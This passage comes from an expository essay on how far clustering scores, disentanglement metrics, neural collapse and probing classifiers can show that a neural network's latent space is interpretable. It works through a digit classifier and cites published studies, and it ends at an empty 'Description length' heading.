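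The label scores have biases too. Putting each of 5,000 digit images in its own cluster groups nothing but still gives an NMI of about 0.52. Adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the value expected by chance, would be 0. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, reports an NMI of 0.96 for a result that misplaced 18 of 100 clusters, and warns that ARI mainly reflects the largest clusters when sizes are unequal. Fränti prefers to count the misplaced clusters, which gives a number readers can interpret.

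### Scoring the plot instead of the latent space

All these scores can also be calculated from the two coordinates of a plot, but they then describe the plot rather than the full space. In *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced a projection called LocalMAP and compared it with others using scores calculated from the plots. For the MNIST images, grouped by digit, the silhouette score was 0.02 with PCA, 0.35 with t-SNE, 0.52 with UMAP and 0.58 with LocalMAP. The images and labels were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the projections.

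This is a reasonable way to compare how clearly different methods display known classes, which was the study's purpose, but 0.58 doesn't measure the separation of the digits themselves. Like Lause and colleagues, Wang, Sun and colleagues distrust distances in the full space, but a plot can't show that its own wider gaps are more accurate than those distances. Projections also don't always create agreement with labels. All twelve methods had negative scores on a collection of newsgroup posts.

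In *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, Vazifeh and Fleischer (2025) projected heartbeats, each a list of 256 numbers, into two dimensions. They found clusters in the resulting plot and calculated the clusters' silhouette, Davies–Bouldin and Calinski–Harabasz scores in the same plot. UMAP scored better than t-SNE, which they attribute to UMAP's tighter clusters. The impostor data described earlier, whose points are all nearly the same distance apart, would also get good scores this way.

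In their one comparison with the full space, Vazifeh and Fleischer found that a classifier that gives each heartbeat the majority label of its nearest neighbours was more accurate in the plots than in the original 256 dimensions. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP "reorganize the data" so that classes become more compact. This may be useful for diagnosis, but the added compactness is produced by the plotting method and is not a property of the full space. When they combined heartbeats from 40 recordings, the plots showed distinct clusters, many of them for single patients, although trustworthiness was only about 0.5.

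### Distance and dimension

Calculating a score from the full activations still requires choosing how to measure distance. In the digit classifier, we could make one of the 64 coordinates 10 times larger by scaling the weights and constant that produce it, then divide the matching column of W by 10. The classifier's ten scores would stay the same for every image, but the distances between activations would change.

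The crossed and uncrossed 7s described earlier have a silhouette score of about 0.12. Multiplying the one coordinate that distinguishes them by 10 raises the score to about 0.7. Two networks that give identical answers can therefore have very different silhouette scores. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance removes this ambiguity, but here it lowers the score to about 0.01, because the gap between the two kinds of 7 made that coordinate's variance large. Cosine distance, another common choice, compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. None of these is the correct distance for every network, so a result that holds for only one of them is weak evidence.

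The number of dimensions matters too. If d coordinates each vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the groups differ by 6 units in only one of them, the silhouette score is roughly

1 − √(2d / (2d + 36)).

The silhouette score is 0.12 in 64 dimensions and 0.009 in 1,000, although a probe on the informative coordinate is equally accurate in both. A low silhouette score in a large model's latent space is therefore poor evidence that a property is missing.

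Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before clustering to limit this effect. Assani Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, tested five reduction methods with four clustering algorithms on 1,165 simulated datasets and 20 real ones. They concluded that the reduction method and the number of dimensions to keep should depend on the data and the clustering algorithm. They left out t-SNE and UMAP because random variation and sensitivity to settings would make the comparison hard to reproduce, but they cite earlier work in which applying UMAP before clustering improved accuracy by up to 60%. Reduction can help find groups, but it doesn't show whether those groups are separated in the full space.

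### The number of clusters and a baseline

Researchers commonly choose the number of clusters by trying several values and keeping the one with the best silhouette or Calinski–Harabasz score. Fränti considers both reliable in practice, but calls the Davies–Bouldin index unstable and often inaccurate. All three require at least two clusters, so this search cannot show that the data form a single group. Zhang and colleagues plotted the heights and weights of 400 men and women, which formed one continuous cloud. Dividing it in two with k-means gave a silhouette score of 0.531.

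A clustering score needs a baseline from data without clusters. Points spread evenly along a line and split at the middle have a silhouette score of 0.63, while a round Gaussian cloud in 64 dimensions, also split in half, scores only about 0.01. No fixed threshold suits both cases, and a score from a two-dimensional plot is not comparable with one from the full space. A fair baseline comes from running the same clustering procedure on simulated points with the same number of dimensions and spread but no groups.

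The usual baseline for scores that use labels is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, reassigns the labels at random, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. There are 15 ways to give two of the six points on the line the label B. In three of them, the two B points are one of the close pairs and nearest-neighbour purity is 1, so perfect purity would occur by chance one time in five.

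With thousands of images, even a trivial association between clusters and labels can score higher than every shuffle of the labels. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) gives a better sense of an association's size by shuffling or replacing only some of the labels in a large archive of datasets. An adjusted Rand index (ARI) below 0.05 corresponded to the loss of more than 80% of the true labels.

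Scoring better than shuffled labels shows only that the labels are related to positions in the latent space. Images of the same digit already resemble each other pixel by pixel, so the raw images would probably pass this test without any network.

Simulated data can also show whether a scoring tool works as intended. *LatentVerse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs many of these tests on a set of activations. The paper validates the software's clustering scores on simulated datasets of 5,000 points, each with 64 coordinates and one of five labels. The silhouette score was 0.89 and NMI was 1.00 on clearly clustered data, compared with about 0.01 and about 0.001 on data without clusters. The accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the labels fell from 100% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

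These results confirm that the scores respond to clusters. Each label in the clustered data had its own cluster, so the validation did not cover a class with several clusters. One of the three researchers who tried the software could not tell whether the groups on the screen were clusters or label classes, and the developers later changed the display.

### One property per coordinate

Clustering scores ignore the direction in which groups differ. Besides separated groups, some researchers want each coordinate to represent one factor, such as slant or stroke thickness, so that a person can read the coordinates one by one. Such a latent space is called disentangled.

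Suppose that slant s and thickness t are each either −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. One network's latent space has coordinates s and t, and another's has coordinates s + t and s − t. The second space is a rotated and enlarged copy of the first, so both have the same silhouette score for any grouping. Both also retain all the information about s and t. For example, half the sum of the second network's coordinates is s, although neither of those coordinates represents slant alone.

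The mutual information gap (MIG) detects this difference. For each factor, it takes the coordinate with the most information about the factor and the coordinate with the second most:

MIG = (I₁ − I₂) / H,

where I₁ and I₂ are the two amounts of mutual information and H is the entropy of the factor. In the first network, one coordinate carries the full bit about slant and the other carries none, so the gap is 1. In the second, s + t equals zero half the time and then reveals nothing about slant. Each coordinate therefore carries half a bit and the gap is 0.

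DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. All three are computed from a model that predicts each factor from all the coordinates, using a measure of how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. A coordinate's disentanglement is 1 if it contributes to only one factor and 0 if it contributes equally to all. Completeness is the extent to which a single coordinate accounts for each factor, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. If a network stored slant twice, in two identical coordinates, the MIG for slant would be 0, although both coordinates would have a disentanglement of 1.

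*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on artificial representations with known structure. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the correlations. It reached 0.97 for a representation that mixed all the factors, because the factors were strongly correlated. It stayed at 1 when the representation kept only one factor. For pure noise with half as many coordinates as samples, it was 0.83.

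The weakness of DCI disentanglement was different, because its score rose with the number of coordinates even when the representation mixed the factors. It went from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found the correlation score unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per coordinate, or about 640 labelled images for the digit classifier. They recommend using far more samples than coordinates and reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one.

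### Can a network find the factors without labels?

Much of the work on disentanglement concerns variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, without using labels. Researchers hoped that suitable training objectives would make each number represent one factor. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data.

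The difficulty is clearest when slant and thickness follow independent bell curves of equal width. Together they form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. An image generator could therefore use either slant and thickness or two mixtures of them as inputs, and produce the same images equally often. This means a method that uses only the images cannot identify which pair is the real one. If its coordinates match one pair, they mix up the other. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent, continuous factors, not just for bell curves. More data would not help, since all the alternatives produce the same images equally often. Real images may have structure that rules some of them out, so the theorem does not settle whether a method can succeed in practice.

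Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image datasets with known factors, six settings per method and 50 random starts for each combination. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random start. A model with a poor setting and a lucky start often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky start. A single well-disentangled model displayed in a paper may therefore be the result of a lucky start.

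They also did not find a way to recognise the good runs without labels. They chose settings that scored well in one experiment and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. When the dataset and metric stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the metric also changed.

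Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because few of their models were well disentangled.

Later work has mostly added information that the theorem excludes. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) worked out what guarantees are possible with limited supervision, such as labels for some factors or pairs of images that share a factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proved that, under certain assumptions, pairs of images that differ in only some factors are enough, even without labels for which factors changed. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) lists other sources of information, including the order of frames in time and several views of the same scene.

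In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) proved that factors can be recovered without labels if each one changes the image in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, all combinations of factor values can occur, and some technical conditions hold. If the factors are independent, at most one may follow a bell curve, which excludes the round cloud. They present the result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the two theorems are compatible because the earlier one concerns arbitrary data and the new one restricts how the factors can act. Whether slant and thickness meet these conditions in real handwriting has to be tested on data.

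Even a perfect score would not show that a network uses the factor. The scores in this section depend only on activations and labels, so they would be just as high if W ignored the factor, as it ignored stroke thickness in the earlier example. They also don't measure human understanding, since no person takes part in calculating them. Locatello and colleagues name interpretability as a promising benefit for future work to demonstrate, and that requires tests with people.

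## What matching the training objective shows

Suppose the digit classifier's latent space has passed the checks so far. The ten groups exist in the full 64-dimensional space, clustering scores computed from the full activations are high, and each group contains one digit. A classifier must tell the digits apart to do well on its training objective, so this result may show only that training succeeded. Whether it also supports a claim of interpretability depends on how often other networks, including ones that have learned nothing sensible, produce the same groups.

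### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard types of image network on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase, the activations that feed the final scores (the 64 numbers in the digit classifier) settled into a regular pattern, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

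1. The activations of training images with the same label shrink towards a single point, the class centre.
2. The class centres become equally far from their common average and from one another.
3. Each row of W, the table that turns activations into scores, lines up with the centre of its class.
4. The network's answer becomes the label of the nearest centre.

A single number tracks the first part. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, a table of how activations vary around their own class centre, and Σ_B the between-class covariance, which describes how the class centres vary around their average. The measure is

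NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K,

where K is the number of classes. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions along which the centres differ and is zero in all others. Ten centres can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. If the centres have a variance of 100 in each of the nine, and activations vary around their centre with a variance of 1, then NC1 is 9 × (1/100) / 10 = 0.009. Complete collapse gives zero.

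Because of the pseudo-inverse, NC1 doesn't measure variation in the other 55 directions of the digit classifier's latent space. NC1 could stay at zero even if stroke thickness varied freely in those directions. The first part of the definition is stricter than NC1 because it requires variation within a class to vanish in every direction.

Papyan and colleagues list "better interpretability" among the benefits of collapse. That is fair for the network's last step, because anyone can follow the rule "choose the nearest of ten centres". But the rule doesn't explain how the earlier layers, which do most of the calculation, move an untidy 4 towards the centre for 4s or the centre for 9s. Complete collapse also removes information that a reader might hope to find in a plot. All the centres are equally far apart, so the 4s are no closer to the 9s than to the 1s, even though 4s look more like 9s.

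### Why training leads to collapse

Cross-entropy alone has no minimum once a network classifies every training image correctly, because doubling W widens the gaps between scores and reduces the error further. Training therefore usually includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied what this combination favours in a simplified model. They assumed that the earlier layers are flexible enough to place each training image anywhere in the latent space, and treated the activations themselves as quantities to optimise. Training then minimises

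E + (λ₁/2)‖W‖² + (λ₂/2)‖A‖² + (λ₃/2)‖c‖²,

where E is the average cross-entropy, A is the table of all the training activations, c holds the constants added to the scores, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares and the λs set the strength of each penalty.

At the minimum, all activations with the same label are identical. If two images of a 4 had different activations, moving both to their midpoint would reduce the penalty without increasing the average error. The error can't increase because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The penalty falls because the midpoint has a smaller squared length than the two points have on average. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have a squared length of 10, while their midpoint (3, 0) has a squared length of 9. Variation along directions that W ignores also disappears, since it adds length without reducing the error.

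The centres are evenly spaced because this separates the classes most efficiently. For a given length, two centres are farther apart when the angle between them is larger. If ten vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine r with one another, the squared length of their sum is 10 + 90r. This can't be negative, so r is at least −1/9. The widest angle they can all share is therefore about 96 degrees, and this arrangement minimises the objective.

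Zhu and colleagues proved that every minimum of the simplified objective has this form if the classes are the same size and the latent space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. If the space has more dimensions than there are classes, the objective also has no inferior local minima where training could get stuck.

Real training penalises the weights of every layer instead of the activations. Zhu and colleagues argue that small weights keep the activations small too. They trained ResNet18, a common image network, with each penalty, and both versions collapsed similarly. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the two versions classified 78.4% and 77.9% of test images correctly.

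### Collapse with random labels

This derivation uses only which images share a label, not what they show, so it predicts that images will group by meaningless labels just as they do by sensible ones. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label in CIFAR10 with a random one, then training ResNet18 and a simpler four-layer network, each in several widths. Networks that were large enough memorised the random labels with zero training error, and their features collapsed into classes. Wider networks fitted the labels better, and their features collapsed more completely.

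Each of the resulting groups mixed aeroplanes, dogs, ships and everything else in the dataset. A plot of the training activations, coloured by the training labels, would still show ten clean patches. Someone who saw only the plot could not tell that the network had learned arbitrary labels.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues fixed W in the evenly spaced arrangement and trained only the rest of the network. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, these networks were as accurate as networks that had learned W. A researcher can therefore decide where each class will go before training begins.

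Collapse is also a poor guide to how well a network handles new images. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 with three different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). All three produced collapse on MNIST and CIFAR10, but the networks differed notably in test accuracy. Collapse describes the activations of the training images, and networks that give those images the same activations can still treat other images differently.

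Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy usually rose during the late phase of training. It increased in 18 of their 21 network-dataset combinations, with a median gain across all 21 of about 0.35 percentage points. In the other three it fell, by as much as 2.7 points for one network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These before-and-after comparisons can't show that collapse caused the gains, because the learning rate also changed during training. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) tested the connection more directly by suppressing collapse during training, and the networks still performed well on new data. Networks can therefore generalise without collapsing. They also collapse when trained on random labels, which give them nothing to generalise.

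### Can people see performance in a plot?

If clean groups reflected good learning, people should at least be able to recognize a poorly trained network from its plot. Draganov and Dohn's informal test, described at the start, comes closest to checking this. Their colleagues looked at t-SNE and UMAP plots of four training stages and tried to pick the stage at which the network had 72% accuracy. They were right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

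Draganov and Dohn do not give the number of colleagues, and the result means little without it. If everyone were guessing, at least two out of four would succeed 26% of the time, but at least ten out of twenty would succeed only 1.4% of the time.

Even if the 50% figure is accurate, the task was fairly easy. The colleagues knew that exactly one of the plots was worse, and they could compare them. A colleague's choice would raise the probability that the chosen plot was the bad one from 25% to 50%. Readers of a paper usually see a single plot, without one from a weaker network beside it. If they want to know how accurate the network is, they can look at its test accuracy.

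### How much a matching picture should change a belief

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(picture | claim true) / P(picture | claim false).

Suppose that, before seeing a plot, a reader gives a 30% probability to the claim that the digit classifier arranges its latent space by features of handwriting that a person would recognise. If the claim is true, the plot is very likely to show ten clean groups, say with probability 0.95. If it is false, the probability is still high, say 0.90, because almost any classifier that fits its training labels will produce such groups. Seeing them therefore raises the odds from 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 to 0.429 × 0.95/0.90 = 0.452, a probability of about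 31%.

These probabilities are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. If successful training produces the picture whether or not the claim is true, the ratio will be close to 1. A higher clustering score is evidence for the claim only if networks for which the claim is true tend to score higher than other successful networks.

The absence of groups would be more informative. With the same numbers, a plot without groups has a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false, so it would lower the reader's belief from 30% to about 18%. A plot that matches the objective is therefore useful mainly as a check that nothing has gone wrong. But t-SNE can fail to show groups that exist, so a plot without groups has to be interpreted carefully.

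### Colouring by the network's own predictions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. For each possible action, a DQN predicts the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The highest of these predictions is the predicted value of the current game state. Mnih and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the last hidden layer's activations for states from Space Invaders, and coloured each point by its predicted value. States with similar predicted values tended to lie near each other.

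Much of this agreement is built into the calculation. The DQN computes its prediction for action k as wₖ·a + cₖ, where a is the activation being plotted. If two activations are a distance D apart, their predictions for that action can differ by at most ‖wₖ‖D, so their values can differ by at most D times the length of the longest wₖ. This holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, which the next section discusses. A plot that keeps close neighbours together and colours them by value should therefore show smooth changes of colour. The guarantee is weaker when even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

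The colours also show the reward the network predicted, not the reward that followed. A DQN with badly mistaken predictions could produce an equally smooth plot. Colouring each point by the score later earned in the game would test whether the predictions were right, although that would still be testing whether training succeeded.

Two other observations by Mnih and colleagues are more informative. Some states that looked different on the screen but had similar predicted values lay close together. The bound above doesn't require this, because two activations can give the same value and still be far apart in directions that don't affect the predictions. They also plotted 30 minutes of human play together with two hours of play by the DQN. The two sets of points had a similar structure and overlapped in places, which Mnih and colleagues took as a sign that the representation also works for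 states produced by another player. The result could have been different, since a person may reach situations that the DQN rarely encounters.

### Collapse and new classes

A defender of these pictures could reply that compact groups are useful beyond the labels that produced them. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, make the best case for this. They measure collapse separately for each pair of classes:

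V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class centres and Var is the average squared distance of a class's activations from its centre. If both variances are 1 and the centres are 10 apart, V is 0.01.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and computed V for the training images, for new images of the same classes, and for classes absent from training. During training, V fell for both the training images and the new images of the same classes. It was mostly much higher for the new classes, but still low enough for the activations to be useful in classifying them. A linear classifier trained on the activations from five labelled examples of each of five new classes could reach about 72% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, where guessing would give 20%.

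They also proved that a small V guarantees a low expected error. For k classes with n labelled examples each, the expected error of a nearest-centre classifier is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples per class, this is 76.8V. The bound is loose, since a V of 0.01 guarantees only that the expected error is below 77%, while guessing would give 80%. A V of 0.001 guarantees an expected error below 8%.

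The number of training classes affected the two kinds of collapse in opposite ways. Networks trained on fewer classes tended to form tighter groups for those classes, because the task was easier. Networks trained on more classes formed looser groups but separated new classes better and learned them more accurately. Choosing the network with the neatest training plot would therefore tend to favor one that transfers badly.

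Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to new images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, note that Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found it only on training data. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as collapse. A network that misclassifies some test images can't collapse completely on them, because the test images' activations can't all be at the centre of the correct class. V can still fall partially, and Galanti and colleagues measured this partial reduction.

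Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, provide similar evidence. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats each possible next token as a class. The usual conditions for collapse are missing. The dataset of children's stories has 29,233 distinct tokens, but the models' latent spaces have at most 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same text can continue in different ways. For example, a comma follows "Once upon a time" in only about three quarters of cases.

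Wu and Papyan nevertheless found that models came closer to collapse when they were larger or trained for longer, and that models closer to collapse predicted new text better. The correlation between collapse and prediction persisted when they varied only the random seed. They suggest that collapse may contribute to generalisation, though a common cause could also explain the correlation across seeds. Geometry in language models can also come from simple word statistics, as a later section explains.

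All these results show that a latent space is useful, but a space that makes new classes easy to learn is useful whether or not anyone understands it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model was trained well than that its latent space is interpretable.

### Structure inside collapsed classes

The second reply is that collapse in practice is never complete, and the variation that remains within a class can be meaningful. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained ResNet18 on the five merged labels until it collapsed by the usual measures. A PCA plot showed five groups, but when they applied t-SNE to each group separately, it split into two clusters that matched the original classes. The split remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

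NC1 can be small even when a merged class contains separate clusters, because it measures variation within classes relative to the distance between them. Suppose two merged classes are 100 units apart, and one of them contains a cluster of dogs and a cluster of aeroplanes that are 1 unit apart, each with a spread of 0.1. On a plot of the whole space, this merged class looks like a single dot, but the gap between dogs and aeroplanes is ten times the spread of each cluster.

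To check that the clusters were more than a product of t-SNE, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used them as labels. They split each merged class in two with k-means, trained a linear classifier on the original activations to predict the resulting ten labels, and tested it on new images. Under the best matching of clusters to original classes, the classifier was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet18 trained on the ten original labels. The training objective did not reward the network for distinguishing dogs from aeroplanes, and the simplified theory predicts that the distinction should disappear.

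The split depended on the network and on how different the merged classes were. When the researchers trained ResNet18 on natural categories from CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed together but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. On the merged CIFAR10 classes, ResNet and DenseNet showed the finer structure but VGG did not, and some training settings made it clearer than others, so we can't assume that a given collapsed network has such structure without checking.

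In another experiment on collapse, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu randomly split each CIFAR10 class into two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters that followed the content of the images. The 20 groups matching the labels appeared later, and even then the two halves of each original class remained closer to each other than to the rest. A plot made at the end of training may therefore show the labels most clearly and the structure of the images least clearly.

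Other aspects of a network's activity can become more varied as the last layer collapses. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracks a measure inspired by connectomes, the maps of functional connections used in brain imaging. Late in training, this measure became more variable among inputs of the same class while their last-layer activations converged.

### Which observations are informative

The simplest improvement is to plot held-out images, which the network was not trained on. This rules out the memorisation seen in the random-label experiment, because memorised labels contain no information about new images. But groups of held-out digits add little to the test accuracy. If a classifier is right about 98% of new images, the activations of those images must lie on the correct side of its boundaries.

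Researchers can learn more from attributes that aren't part of the training objective, such as whether a 7 is crossed. Successful training doesn't guarantee that the network will separate crossed from uncrossed 7s, and complete collapse would merge them. Suppose a researcher gives this separation a probability of 0.6 if the network arranges digits by recognisable features of handwriting and 0.1 if it doesn't. Finding the separation would then raise the researcher's belief in that arrangement from 30% to 72%, whereas finding the ten groups would raise it only to 31%.

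The researcher has to make sure that the attribute isn't just a proxy for the label. A 1 usually contains less ink than an 8, so any latent space that separates digits will appear to organise images by amount of ink. The researcher therefore has to check whether this organisation remains among images of the same digit. The crossed 7s avoid this problem because crossed and uncrossed 7s have the same label. However, they also differ in their pixels, so a network with random weights might separate them too. If it did so as often as a trained network, the probability of 0.1 would be far too low.

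## Probes: testing whether information can be read from the space

The standard tool for measuring what information activations contain is a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. Researchers can use probes to test whether training separated the crossed 7s from the uncrossed ones, or whether a network with random weights would separate them too. Unlike a clustering score, a probe can give each coordinate its own weight, so it could tell the two kinds of 7 apart in the earlier example even though distances barely separated them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words.

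### From activations to a score

For the digit classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run images of 7s through the trained network and record the 64-number activation for each. The network's weights stay frozen, so training the probe can't change the activations.
2. Label each image as crossed or uncrossed, and set some of the images aside for testing.
3. Train the probe on the remaining images. A linear probe computes p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))), the probability that the 7 with activation a is crossed. Training chooses the 64 weights in w and the constant b to minimise cross-entropy, usually with a penalty on large weights.
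4. Count how often the probe favours the right label on the test images.

The test images are essential because a linear probe can fit meaningless labels. With 64 weights and a constant, it can almost always separate 65 training images perfectly, whatever their labels.

The risk of overfitting is greater in large models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer would derail, using the model's activation just before it began to answer. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, but there were only 100 prompts. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. They also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how well probes scored by chance. Because 42 prompts had one label and 58 the other, they reported balanced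 accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two labels. A probe that always predicted the more common label would have an ordinary accuracy of 58% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

For a numerical property such as slant, the probe is a regression, usually scored by R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations from the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

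Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. It is hard to tell without knowing what a probe could score on simpler inputs, on a random network, or by memorising its training examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the problem of probes memorising answers. They studied ELMo, a language model that computes an activation for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict from the activation which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word had. Most English words nearly always have the same tag. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the word and remembering its tag, even if the network had learned nothing about grammar.

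To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" received the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag wherever it appeared, in both the training and the test sentences. They called the prediction of these tags a control task. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is then

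selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The second and third probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

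All three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the largest one memorises random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, a popular way to prevent overfitting by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

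Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe even if that layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

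A control task gives a word the same random tag every time it appears, so a probe can memorise the tags and apply them to test sentences. Ordinary label shuffling gives every occurrence of "dog" its own random tag, which leaves no rule to carry over, and accuracy falls to chance. Because control tasks depend on inputs that recur, there is no direct equivalent for crossed and uncrossed handwritten 7s. Belinkov notes that it is also unclear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still uses control tasks for individual words, to estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from memorising them.

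### Is memorisation a problem?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes for their selectivity. In their view, the natural aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations R and the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation R is known. The difference is the information that the activation carries about the property. A probe's cross-entropy on a large test set can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on that information. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT, a widely studied language model, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain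 at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe would give a lower figure for the same activations, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

They also question whether probes should be penalised for memorising. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training tag, or the most common tag if the word did not appear in training. Choosing a probe for high selectivity therefore favours one that memorises badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

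Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, on their information-theoretic view, a perfect probe would tell us about English and nothing about BERT. A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information than the input does. The digit classifier's 64 numbers, for example, can't contain more information about the bar on a 7 than the 784 pixels do. BERT almost never gives two sentences the same activations, so in principle its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

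Networks can differ in how easily a probe extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that probing study this ease of extraction, but they do not define it. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT's activations than from fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always below 9% of H(T). In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so even their best probes missed some information. Part of speech may be a poor test of what context adds, since it can mostly be predicted from the word itself.

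Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem with control tasks. Control accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. They trained probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.75% on the trained network and 35.76% on the random one. For a probe with a hidden layer, the figures were 69.58% and 45.71%. A probe can therefore have lower selectivity because the activations make words easier to identify.

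Li and colleagues also tested a method that adds a trained prefix to the model's input instead of attaching a probe. On trained GPT-2, it had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the random network, it predicted real parts of speech with only 13.14% accuracy, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the two probes reached 38.84% and 47.89%. By that test, it learned the least on its own. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same activations, but it doesn't cleanly separate what the probe contributes to a score from what the network contributes.

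### Description length

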